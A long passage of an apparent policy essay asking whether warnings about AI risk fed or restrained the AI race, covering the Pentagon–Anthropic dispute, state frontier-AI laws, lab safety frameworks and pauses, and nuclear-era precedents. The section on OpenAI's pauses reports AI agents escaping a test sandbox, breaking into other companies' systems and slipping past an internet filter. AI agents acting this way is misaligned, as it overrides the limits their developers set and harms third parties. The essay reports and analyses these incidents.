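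*How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued in March 2026 that warnings had already fed the race. Marcus wrote that by insisting AI would soon change everything, "doomers" had given the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on language models. He said governments had come to want the technology so much that they had "taken it by force". Marcus was building on an essay by Casey Mock, which BB (2026) quotes at length in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda*. Mock compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who is driven past a McDonald's after watching endless advertisements for Happy Meals.

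Both men were writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which two courts have since examined. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said that Claude could not yet be trusted to fight on its own, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible.

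On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

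So the government expelled Claude, and came no closer to seizing it than a threat that Hegseth did not carry out. The courts disagreed about his motives, but neither court's explanation fits a seizure. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law. They held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

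Marcus has better evidence that officials wanted the technology. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models in the same post that banned the company. The day after he signed the formal designation, an under secretary was still sending Amodei contract language and telling him "we are very close here". In April agencies began arranging to use Mythos. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive hacking.

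But the military had been using Claude for well over a year before the dispute, and government customers had only praised its performance. Officials who had seen what it could do didn't need anyone to tell them it was a turning point in history. Marcus claimed only that hype was "perhaps in part" responsible for Hegseth's aggression. Hegseth's post also mocked Anthropic for the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, so he certainly didn't share the movement's fears, even if it had taught him that AI was powerful.

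In the dispute, the department cited worries about AI as a reason to exclude a supplier. Its written justification described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. This looks like legitimation, since the same reasoning would have excluded the competitors the department kept.

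### Belfield's sprint and the companies' spending

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, worried that people who feared AI would themselves call for a race. He compared them to the sincere people at RAND who had believed in the missile gap. People in AI safety might become convinced that an unsafe rival, most likely China, had a real chance of building AGI first. They would then press for an American "sprint", and might discover too late that nobody had been racing them. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year, and Belfield estimated that an equivalent AI project would cost about $84 billion a year.

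Private companies have far exceeded that figure. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, nearly nine times Belfield's sum. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

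The comparison exaggerates how much the companies are spending on the race to AGI. The totals cover all their capital spending worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses and data centres for ordinary business customers. Many of the AI chips run existing models for paying users instead of training stronger ones. The American economy has also grown, so 0.4 per cent of it would now be nearer $125 billion. But even a third of the companies' total would be about twice that.

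Belfield was right to expect spending on that scale, but he pictured a government project that needed fear of a rival to justify its cost, because an atomic bomb has no paying customers. AI has more than a billion users, and companies can raise the money by promising investors a profit.

### Profit, China and visible capability

Profit is one of three obvious rivals to the theory that warnings feed the race. If fear of superintelligence drove the spending, companies whose leaders take the danger seriously should spend more readily than the others, but they don't seem to. Mark Zuckerberg, who called Musk's fears hysterical, runs one of the four big spenders, and Satya Nadella, who said he was not at all worried about AGI, runs another. Warnings may still have affected both men indirectly, because each was responding to the success of ChatGPT, which came from OpenAI, a laboratory founded partly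 out of fear of superintelligence. Many people who have never thought about extinction also now have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on hopes for AI.

Rivalry with China is harder to separate from the warnings, because the warnings can strengthen it. One way to separate them is to compare AI with telecommunications equipment or batteries, where Washington also treats a Chinese lead as a threat but nobody warns that the technology could end the world. If officials pushed just as hard in those fields, rivalry alone would be enough to explain their push on AI. If they pushed much harder on AI, the warnings might explain some of the difference, but so might AI's greater economic and military value.

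The third cause is what people can see AI do. The Trump administration had heard predictions about superintelligence for more than a year before April 2026, but according to Axios, it began acting as the industry's gatekeeper only because of Mythos, which found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This suggests that demonstrations influence officials more than arguments do. But Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was both a demonstration and a warning, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

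Internal documents would be better evidence. If officials and executives cited test results, sales or Chinese models when they approved new projects, the warnings probably made little difference. If they repeated AI risk thinkers' arguments about decisive advantage, the case that the warnings backfired would be much stronger. Hegseth's memo is one such document, and it supports commercial innovation as the cause. Researchers could also run an experiment in which executives or officials read descriptions of a rival's model and say how much they would spend to catch up. The descriptions should vary claims about the model's power separately from claims about its danger, because one may raise spending while the other lowers it, and a study that always presented them together would miss this.

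It might be possible to warn people about AI without making it look like such a big prize. CISAC criticized comparisons between AI and nuclear attack and suggested nuclear winter as a better analogy, since AI may disrupt the world's systems in uncertain and spreading ways. That analogy gives nobody a reason to race, because nobody would want to own a nuclear winter. Amodei gave a similar kind of warning when he argued to the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. But someone who believes that superintelligence could give its owner decisive power, or kill everyone, can't honestly leave that out because the power might attract a military.

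### Laboratories that ask others to slow them down

In 2026 the frontier labs themselves began to ask for outside restraint. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about AI that designs its own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic wrote that without worldwide coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026).

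Goldstein reports that Anthropic set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The company pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever kept going during a pause "could inherit the lead". Goldstein noticed that the company never mentioned China, though he thought no pause was possible without it. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the appeal came only days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic wanted to stop the race or stay at the front of it.

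OpenAI's leaders later gave similar warnings. Altman said in the summer that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped with the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and they wondered how to alert people. OpenAI then spent three years developing the method behind those results. Pachocki now thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that his essay appeared three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Two days after the essay, OpenAI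 announced that an even stronger unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

This is roughly how the teams behave in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They understand the danger, but none expects to gain by being careful alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could escape the race by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on limits, and the laboratories were asking for something similar. The laboratories were already racing when they made these appeals, so it is hard to call the appeals a cause of the race.

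A company also risks little by asking for outside restraint that nobody is likely to impose. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have long asked for one thing in public and paid lobbyists to seek the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and elsewhere that would have required independent audits, as Axios reported. An audit law in one state would not have made OpenAI stop, and it would have bound the company's competitors there too, so the need to keep up with them does not explain the opposition well. OpenAI may have had other objections to those bills. But a company's response to a proposed binding rule is better evidence of whether it wants restraint than a request for a worldwide agreement is.

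## What restraint AI warnings have produced

Warnings about AI have also led to some restraint. By December 2026 three American states had passed safety laws for the largest AI models, the frontier labs had published safety rules for themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both interrupted some of their training. Most of these measures require companies to disclose what they are doing, and few can slow a company down. The interruptions in training lasted only weeks.

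### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill the governor vetoed in 2024, as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. MIRI would forbid any training that uses more than a hundredth of that number of operations.

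These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, they must report on its abilities and risks. According to Brookings, they have 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

SB 53 doesn't limit what a company may train. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, notes that it neither sets a fixed testing regime nor requires a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use internally. For a company large enough to face the main duties, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, though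 the limit applies to each violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of the first violation, over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company follows its framework, but a company can follow its framework without slowing down.

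Arguments about catastrophe probably mattered most in California. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, before Mythos and the break-ins of 2026, so legislators were acting largely on a forecast. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident, a category taken directly from AI risk reasoning. Illinois's motives are less clear, because its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials.

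### What Congress has proposed

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None goes as far as the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed.

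| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over release | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block them | Regulator could cap the growth of capabilities or of the resources used |

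The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill had one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also dates Washington's change of mind to the announcement of Mythos. But the SAFE AI Act's limits on pace address the danger of AI improving itself faster than people can supervise it. No incident had shown that happening, so the drafters had to rely on forecasts.

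The White House preferred voluntary measures. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" that month, then signed an accord with the heads of six companies on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire the auditors.

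Voluntary restraint can also be legally risky. After several laboratory heads endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown.

### How the labs' safety frameworks work

The frameworks that these laws require began as voluntary policies such as Anthropic's 2023 policy, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. Meeting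 the framework's conditions for release took time, but reaching the highest level of danger did not prevent the release.

A company can also change its framework. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August, as its models approached the limits in it, and Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause. The new laws make it harder to abandon frameworks altogether. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices met California's law, SB 53, and the European Union's code. But SB 53 lets companies decide much of what their frameworks contain, so it does more to make them keep a framework than to hold them to any particular limit.

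### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

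OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the first pause on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also introduced monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were.

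The second pause began with a training run on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

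### Whether the incidents or the arguments caused the pauses

The incidents explain the timing of these pauses. OpenAI's founders had known the general argument since 2015, but the company disclosed the pauses only after its agents had broken out. Any software company whose product had broken into another firm's computers would probably have switched it off and fixed the fault, whatever its managers thought about superintelligence.

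But OpenAI did more than repair a fault. One of its two reasons for the first pause was Astra's measured hacking ability, which called for a response because the company had set a threshold in advance. Most of the framework behind that threshold dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out. Without the threshold, OpenAI might have treated Astra's hacking ability only as a selling point. The company also held back its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, which it would not have needed just to secure a network.

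Earlier thinking about risk affected the second pause more directly. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a written argument that a training run is safe enough to continue. According to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the safety case no longer supported the other runs either, which gave OpenAI a reason to pause them too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already used safety cases, but AI risk thinkers had long predicted the kind of behaviour that OpenAI was using them to guard against.

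Warnings may also have influenced OpenAI through its staff. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but a company preparing to sell shares would say this whether or not it was true, because it would rather appear careful than caught off guard.

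Every major AI lab had reported a security incident by August, according to Axios. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that in early September Anthropic became only the second to disclose a pause, which had lasted several weeks. People who feared AI helped found both companies, so earlier warnings may have prepared them to respond. But the incidents were not equally serious, and other companies may have paused without telling anyone. Internal messages from July would be better evidence, especially if they showed which options OpenAI's managers considered and which reasons persuaded them. Based on public evidence, the incidents caused the pauses, and the earlier warnings probably made them broader than an ordinary security repair would have been.

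### The pace of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, so it can show whether the most capable models improved more slowly in autumn 2026, when the laboratories promised to pace themselves. Epoch AI reported that September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra then held the record at 169. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. At the earlier rate, the record would have risen by two to three points in the 67 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, but it rose by five.

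OpenAI's pauses were too short to have much effect on a trend like this. Even if the company had made no progress during the two weeks in August and the 11 days in September, it would have lost about one point at the usual rate. The actual loss could have been smaller, because some research continued, or larger, because the largest run stayed on hold for longer.

The rising scores don't show that the warnings failed, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without them. If the index would have risen by 18 points a year without the warnings, it would have gained 36 points over two years instead of 28, and the warnings delayed progress by a little over five months. If it would have risen by only 10 points a year, the warnings sped progress up. They could also have done both, by inspiring people to found laboratories and later persuading those laboratories to be more careful, and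 the index would show only the net result.

The index is also a poor measure of some kinds of restraint. Audits and incident reports may make AI safer without lowering any score. Withholding a model can keep the highest public score down without slowing the research behind the model. And if AI is speeding up its own development, companies could be holding back more than before while scores rise faster.

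The trend since September 2024 rules out a six-month halt by every frontier lab, which the 2023 letter asked for. Such a halt should have kept the record flat when it would otherwise have risen by about seven points, and no flat period like that has occurred. To detect a smaller effect, researchers would need to compare the labs' internal schedules, written before an incident or a new law, with the dates on which they trained and released their models.

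### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Supporters of modest laws often describe them as a beginning. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. One practical reason to start this way is that a government can't enforce a strict law without people who know how to test models, records of past failures and an office to collect them. SB 53 gave California's emergency services office the job of collecting incident reports. In September 2026 the state also set up systems to certify independent evaluators and register AI auditors. A later law could make a model's release depend on what these evaluators and auditors find, much as the MONITOR Act would.

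Critics worry that a weak rule makes continued AI development seem legitimate. A company that passes a test it designed can tell the public it has met the standard, and legislators who have passed one law may feel they have dealt with the problem. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent and could forestall stronger regulation. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

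So far the rules have become stricter. California required disclosure in 2025, Illinois added audits in 2026, and members of Congress then proposed letting the government block models. An earlier federal draft, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three proposals under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. Supporters of modest laws would expect this shift, but Mythos and the summer's break-ins could explain it equally well, and Congress has not passed any of the three. The two views are easier to apply to a particular bill than to weak rules in general. A law that requires only disclosure can still be useful if it leaves governments free to demand more later. SB 53 does this for California, but if Hashim is right, Anthropic's draft would not do it for the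 country.

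## Nuclear warnings that fed or slowed the arms race

People who urge restraint on AI may have more in common with the scientists and campaigners who warned about nuclear weapons than with the strategists. Brodie and Wohlstetter advised officials on how to live with the bomb, while the scientists told presidents and the public how dangerous it was. Many of those scientists had helped to build it, much as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work at the companies that worry them. MIRI looked into this precedent in 2014 as part of its research into early attempts to avert predicted dangers. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace questioned Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about the physicist Leo Szilárd.

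The comparison is more favourable to AI risk thinkers, but not very reassuring. Some nuclear warnings helped bring about agreements, while others helped start or enlarge weapons programmes.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea secret. By the summer of 1939 German scientists had split the uranium atom, and he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. He helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt on 2 August.

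Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were now conceivable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes his example of a single bomb, carried by boat, that might destroy a whole port. He believed the German government was supporting research in this area and urged the United States to do the same. The letter was therefore a warning about a rival, not a plea for restraint. It is closer to Altman's 2015 email about beating Google to AI than to the 2023 call for a pause.

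According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history, Roosevelt did not discuss the letter until 11 October, when his friend Alexander Sachs, an economist, briefed him. Roosevelt worried about the cost, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the president set up a committee on uranium, which soon recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments.

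Whether the letter caused the Manhattan Project is less clear. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital, but Roosevelt approved a serious effort only in October 1941, two years after Sachs's visit and after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* says that progress was slow until researchers had determined how much uranium a bomb needed and confirmed that plutonium would also work. OSTI calls Roosevelt's approval of research in 1939 "merely the first decision among many". Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, cautions that nobody can know how history would have gone without one particular person.

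The fear behind the letter probably mattered more than the letter itself. British scientists also feared a German bomb, so the warning reached Washington by more than one route. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have spent so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project.

In 1939 it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that the German effort was a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. But according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, who led the effort, told a military delegation of his doubts in June 1942, and Germany gave up the idea of a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled that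 production was at least two years away even with maximum support. The Nuclear Museum, which quotes him, adds that the Germans never achieved a chain reaction. Most of the American spending came after Germany had given up, so the United States was competing with a rival that had decided not to compete, as it was during the missile gap fifteen years later.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that Allied intelligence learned of the German decision but failed to share it, and suggests that sharing it might have prevented the atomic age. That is doubtful, because by 1945 the project no longer depended on the fear of Germany that had helped to start it. Germany surrendered in May, but the Americans finished the bomb anyway and dropped two on Japan in August. Szilárd spent that summer collecting signatures for a petition to limit its use, and Einstein came to regret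 his letter.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

After Hiroshima, scientists from the Manhattan Project's laboratories formed organisations to influence atomic policy. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes most of these scientists as young, working researchers rather than the project's famous leaders. They wanted civilians to control atomic energy at home and an international body to control it everywhere else, much as the Baruch Plan proposed.

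Atomic scientists tried to win public support by frightening people. The historian Paul Boyer gives many examples in *Fallout* (1998). The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." A 1947 story in *Reader's Digest* described an atomic explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science. These appeals usually ended with a call for international control, which the scientists saw as the only alternative to extinction.

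Some contemporaries thought this was a mistake. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could gain by cooperating. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, called fear "an unreliable ally".

Boyer argues that the campaign backfired. Many Americans accepted that the bomb was terrifying but concluded that they would be safest if their country had more and bigger bombs than anyone else. The public overwhelmingly supported President Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test. These Americans reacted like the competitor who believes a warning about AI's power and discounts the rest of it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and had taken part in the campaign, came to the same view in January 1951, writing that the scientists had left the public "half-educated"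 and had frightened many people into "abject fear or blind hatred".

Boyer says in one place that the campaign's main effect was "probably" to increase support for stockpiling, but in another he makes the stronger claim that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood "were rooted in" the terror that the scientists had cultivated. The weaker claim is plausible, but his evidence for the stronger one is mainly the order of events and the testimony of a disappointed campaigner. He also grants that Soviet policy and anticommunism at home helped to end the scientists' influence, and both would have made Americans want more bombs even without the scientists' warnings.

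Others explain the failure without blaming fear. Melillo, in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, thinks the campaign never told people what to do. Radio announcements in 1946 urged listeners to read newspapers and form discussion groups. The scientists disagreed among themselves and could not raise money for a pamphlet explaining the issue. They had also failed to persuade Truman, who told Robert Oppenheimer in October 1945 that he thought the Soviets would never develop a bomb.

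Melillo also cites a poll from that month in which only 17 per cent of Americans wanted to put atomic bomb production under the United Nations Security Council. Most of the campaign came later, so it can't have created the public's reluctance to share control, though it may have hardened that reluctance. Drueding points to the negotiations at the United Nations, which ended in deadlock. American opinion had little effect on foreign leaders, so even a perfect campaign in the United States might have failed. Accusations of communist sympathies then drove scientists out of politics.

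The scientists had one success, when they helped defeat a bill that they thought would give the military control of atomic research. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that set up a civilian commission. Boyer dismisses this as the appearance of civilian control, but the scientists' success fits Drueding's explanation, since Congress could pass the law without Soviet agreement.

### The freeze and "Star Wars"

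In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It led to the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which grew quickly after President Reagan began enlarging the American arsenal and spoke of a nuclear war limited to Europe. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, and that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent for a freeze. In the autumn of 1982 voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum.

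On 23 March 1983, a week after the House of Representatives had begun debating a freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that the press called "Star Wars". He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and spoke of eventually eliminating them. The freeze campaigners had accused him of risking nuclear war, but he was now promising more than they were. A freeze would have left both countries able to destroy each other, and Reagan said he wanted to end that threat.

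White House papers show that Reagan's staff had been looking for a way to take over the freeze movement's appeal. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, quotes an aide who argued that the administration would not co-opt much of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". Edward Teller had joined Szilárd in raising the alarm in 1939 and later led work on the hydrogen bomb. In July 1982 he wrote to Reagan recommending missile defence, partly as "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, adds that Congress was due to vote in May 1983 on the MX missile, which it had refused to fund a few months earlier. She draws on the writer Frances FitzGerald, who thinks that Reagan's speech on missile defence was aimed mainly at American politics.

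But Reagan had been interested in missile defence for much longer. George Shultz, his secretary of state, described the background in a memoir excerpted online by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. In 1967 Reagan, then governor of California, heard Teller explain his research on it. In 1979 he visited the underground headquarters that tracked incoming missiles and learned that nobody could stop even one. The Republican platform of July 1980 promised research on missile defence, and a small White House group began discussing it secretly in September 1981, before the freeze had become a mass movement.

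Robert McFarlane, who organised the administration's campaign against the nuclear freeze, told Shultz that he supported SDI mainly as a bargaining chip for arms talks. He also supported it because he was worried by the administration's failure to find an acceptable way of basing the MX missile.

The freeze probably affected when Reagan announced missile defence and how he described it, but it does not explain why he wanted it. Shultz reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the idea in February but that the timing of the speech still surprised them. Military planning alone would not explain such a hurry.

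The House still passed a freeze resolution in May after the speech, but Congress authorised money for the MX the following week and the Senate later rejected the resolution. SDI hurt the movement over a longer period. Santese notes that campaigners found it hard to organise protests against a research project, and that after September 1984 Gallup asked about SDI instead of the freeze. SDI's effect on the arms race is less certain. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said it would make the race worse, and the programme cost billions of dollars without producing the shield. But Shultz thought it gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to negotiate.

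### Fallout and the test ban

The campaign against nuclear testing had a much clearer result. After a series of American tests in 1954, the public gradually learned that the explosions were spreading strontium-90 and other radioactive substances around the world, and that these were getting into pastures, mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Officials played down the danger, but scientists and journalists kept publicising it. In 1957 peace activists founded SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which filled Madison Square Garden for a rally in May 1960. By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing.

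In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. Boyer thinks public fear of fallout played a crucial part in the agreement. He also mentions the Cuban missile crisis, which had made nuclear war seem close and was followed by better relations between the superpowers. Fear of fallout can explain why a ban was popular, but Americans had favoured a halt for years before the treaty, so the crisis may better explain why it came in 1963.

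The 1963 test ban treaty dealt with the fallout that had frightened people but did not slow weapons development. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison exaggerates the increase, because a temporary halt in testing covered nearly three of the earlier five years. Even so, the physicist Bernard Feld had reason to call the treaty an "ecological blessing" and an "arms-control disaster". Teller had fiercely opposed the treaty, but it left weapons designers free to continue their work.

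It also weakened the movement that had called for it. The Student Peace Union drew hundreds of delegates to its conventions around 1960. Only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded.

### Whether the freeze led to arms talks

Reagan opposed the freeze, but it seems to have pushed him towards negotiation. In the spring of 1982 his administration set up a group to counter the movement, and its papers show that officials wanted him to look as worried about nuclear war as the public was. On 9 May he proposed talks on reducing strategic weapons. Santese argues that public pressure made him do this before he had completed the build-up he thought he needed to negotiate from strength.

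A government can propose arms talks without wanting an agreement. In November 1981, under pressure from protests in Europe, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union removed all of its own medium-range missiles. Santese says that officials expected a refusal and hoped the refusal would make Moscow look unreasonable. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted something close to that offer, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating such missiles.

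Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for this and for later reductions. He notes that Reagan began saying in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and that Gorbachev met Western campaigners and acknowledged their influence on his thinking. Maar also believes the movement was effective, but admits that other historians disagree. Some credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, which would also help to explain SDI. The American freeze campaign was shrinking by the time of the main treaties, and Reagan had won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported a freeze. There is good evidence that the movement brought forward the offer of talks, but the agreements depended much more on Gorbachev.

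### What separated the outcomes

In the table, "check" means that each side could find out whether the other was keeping its promise.

| Warning | Rival thought to be building? | Could each side check the remedy? | Technical answer on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
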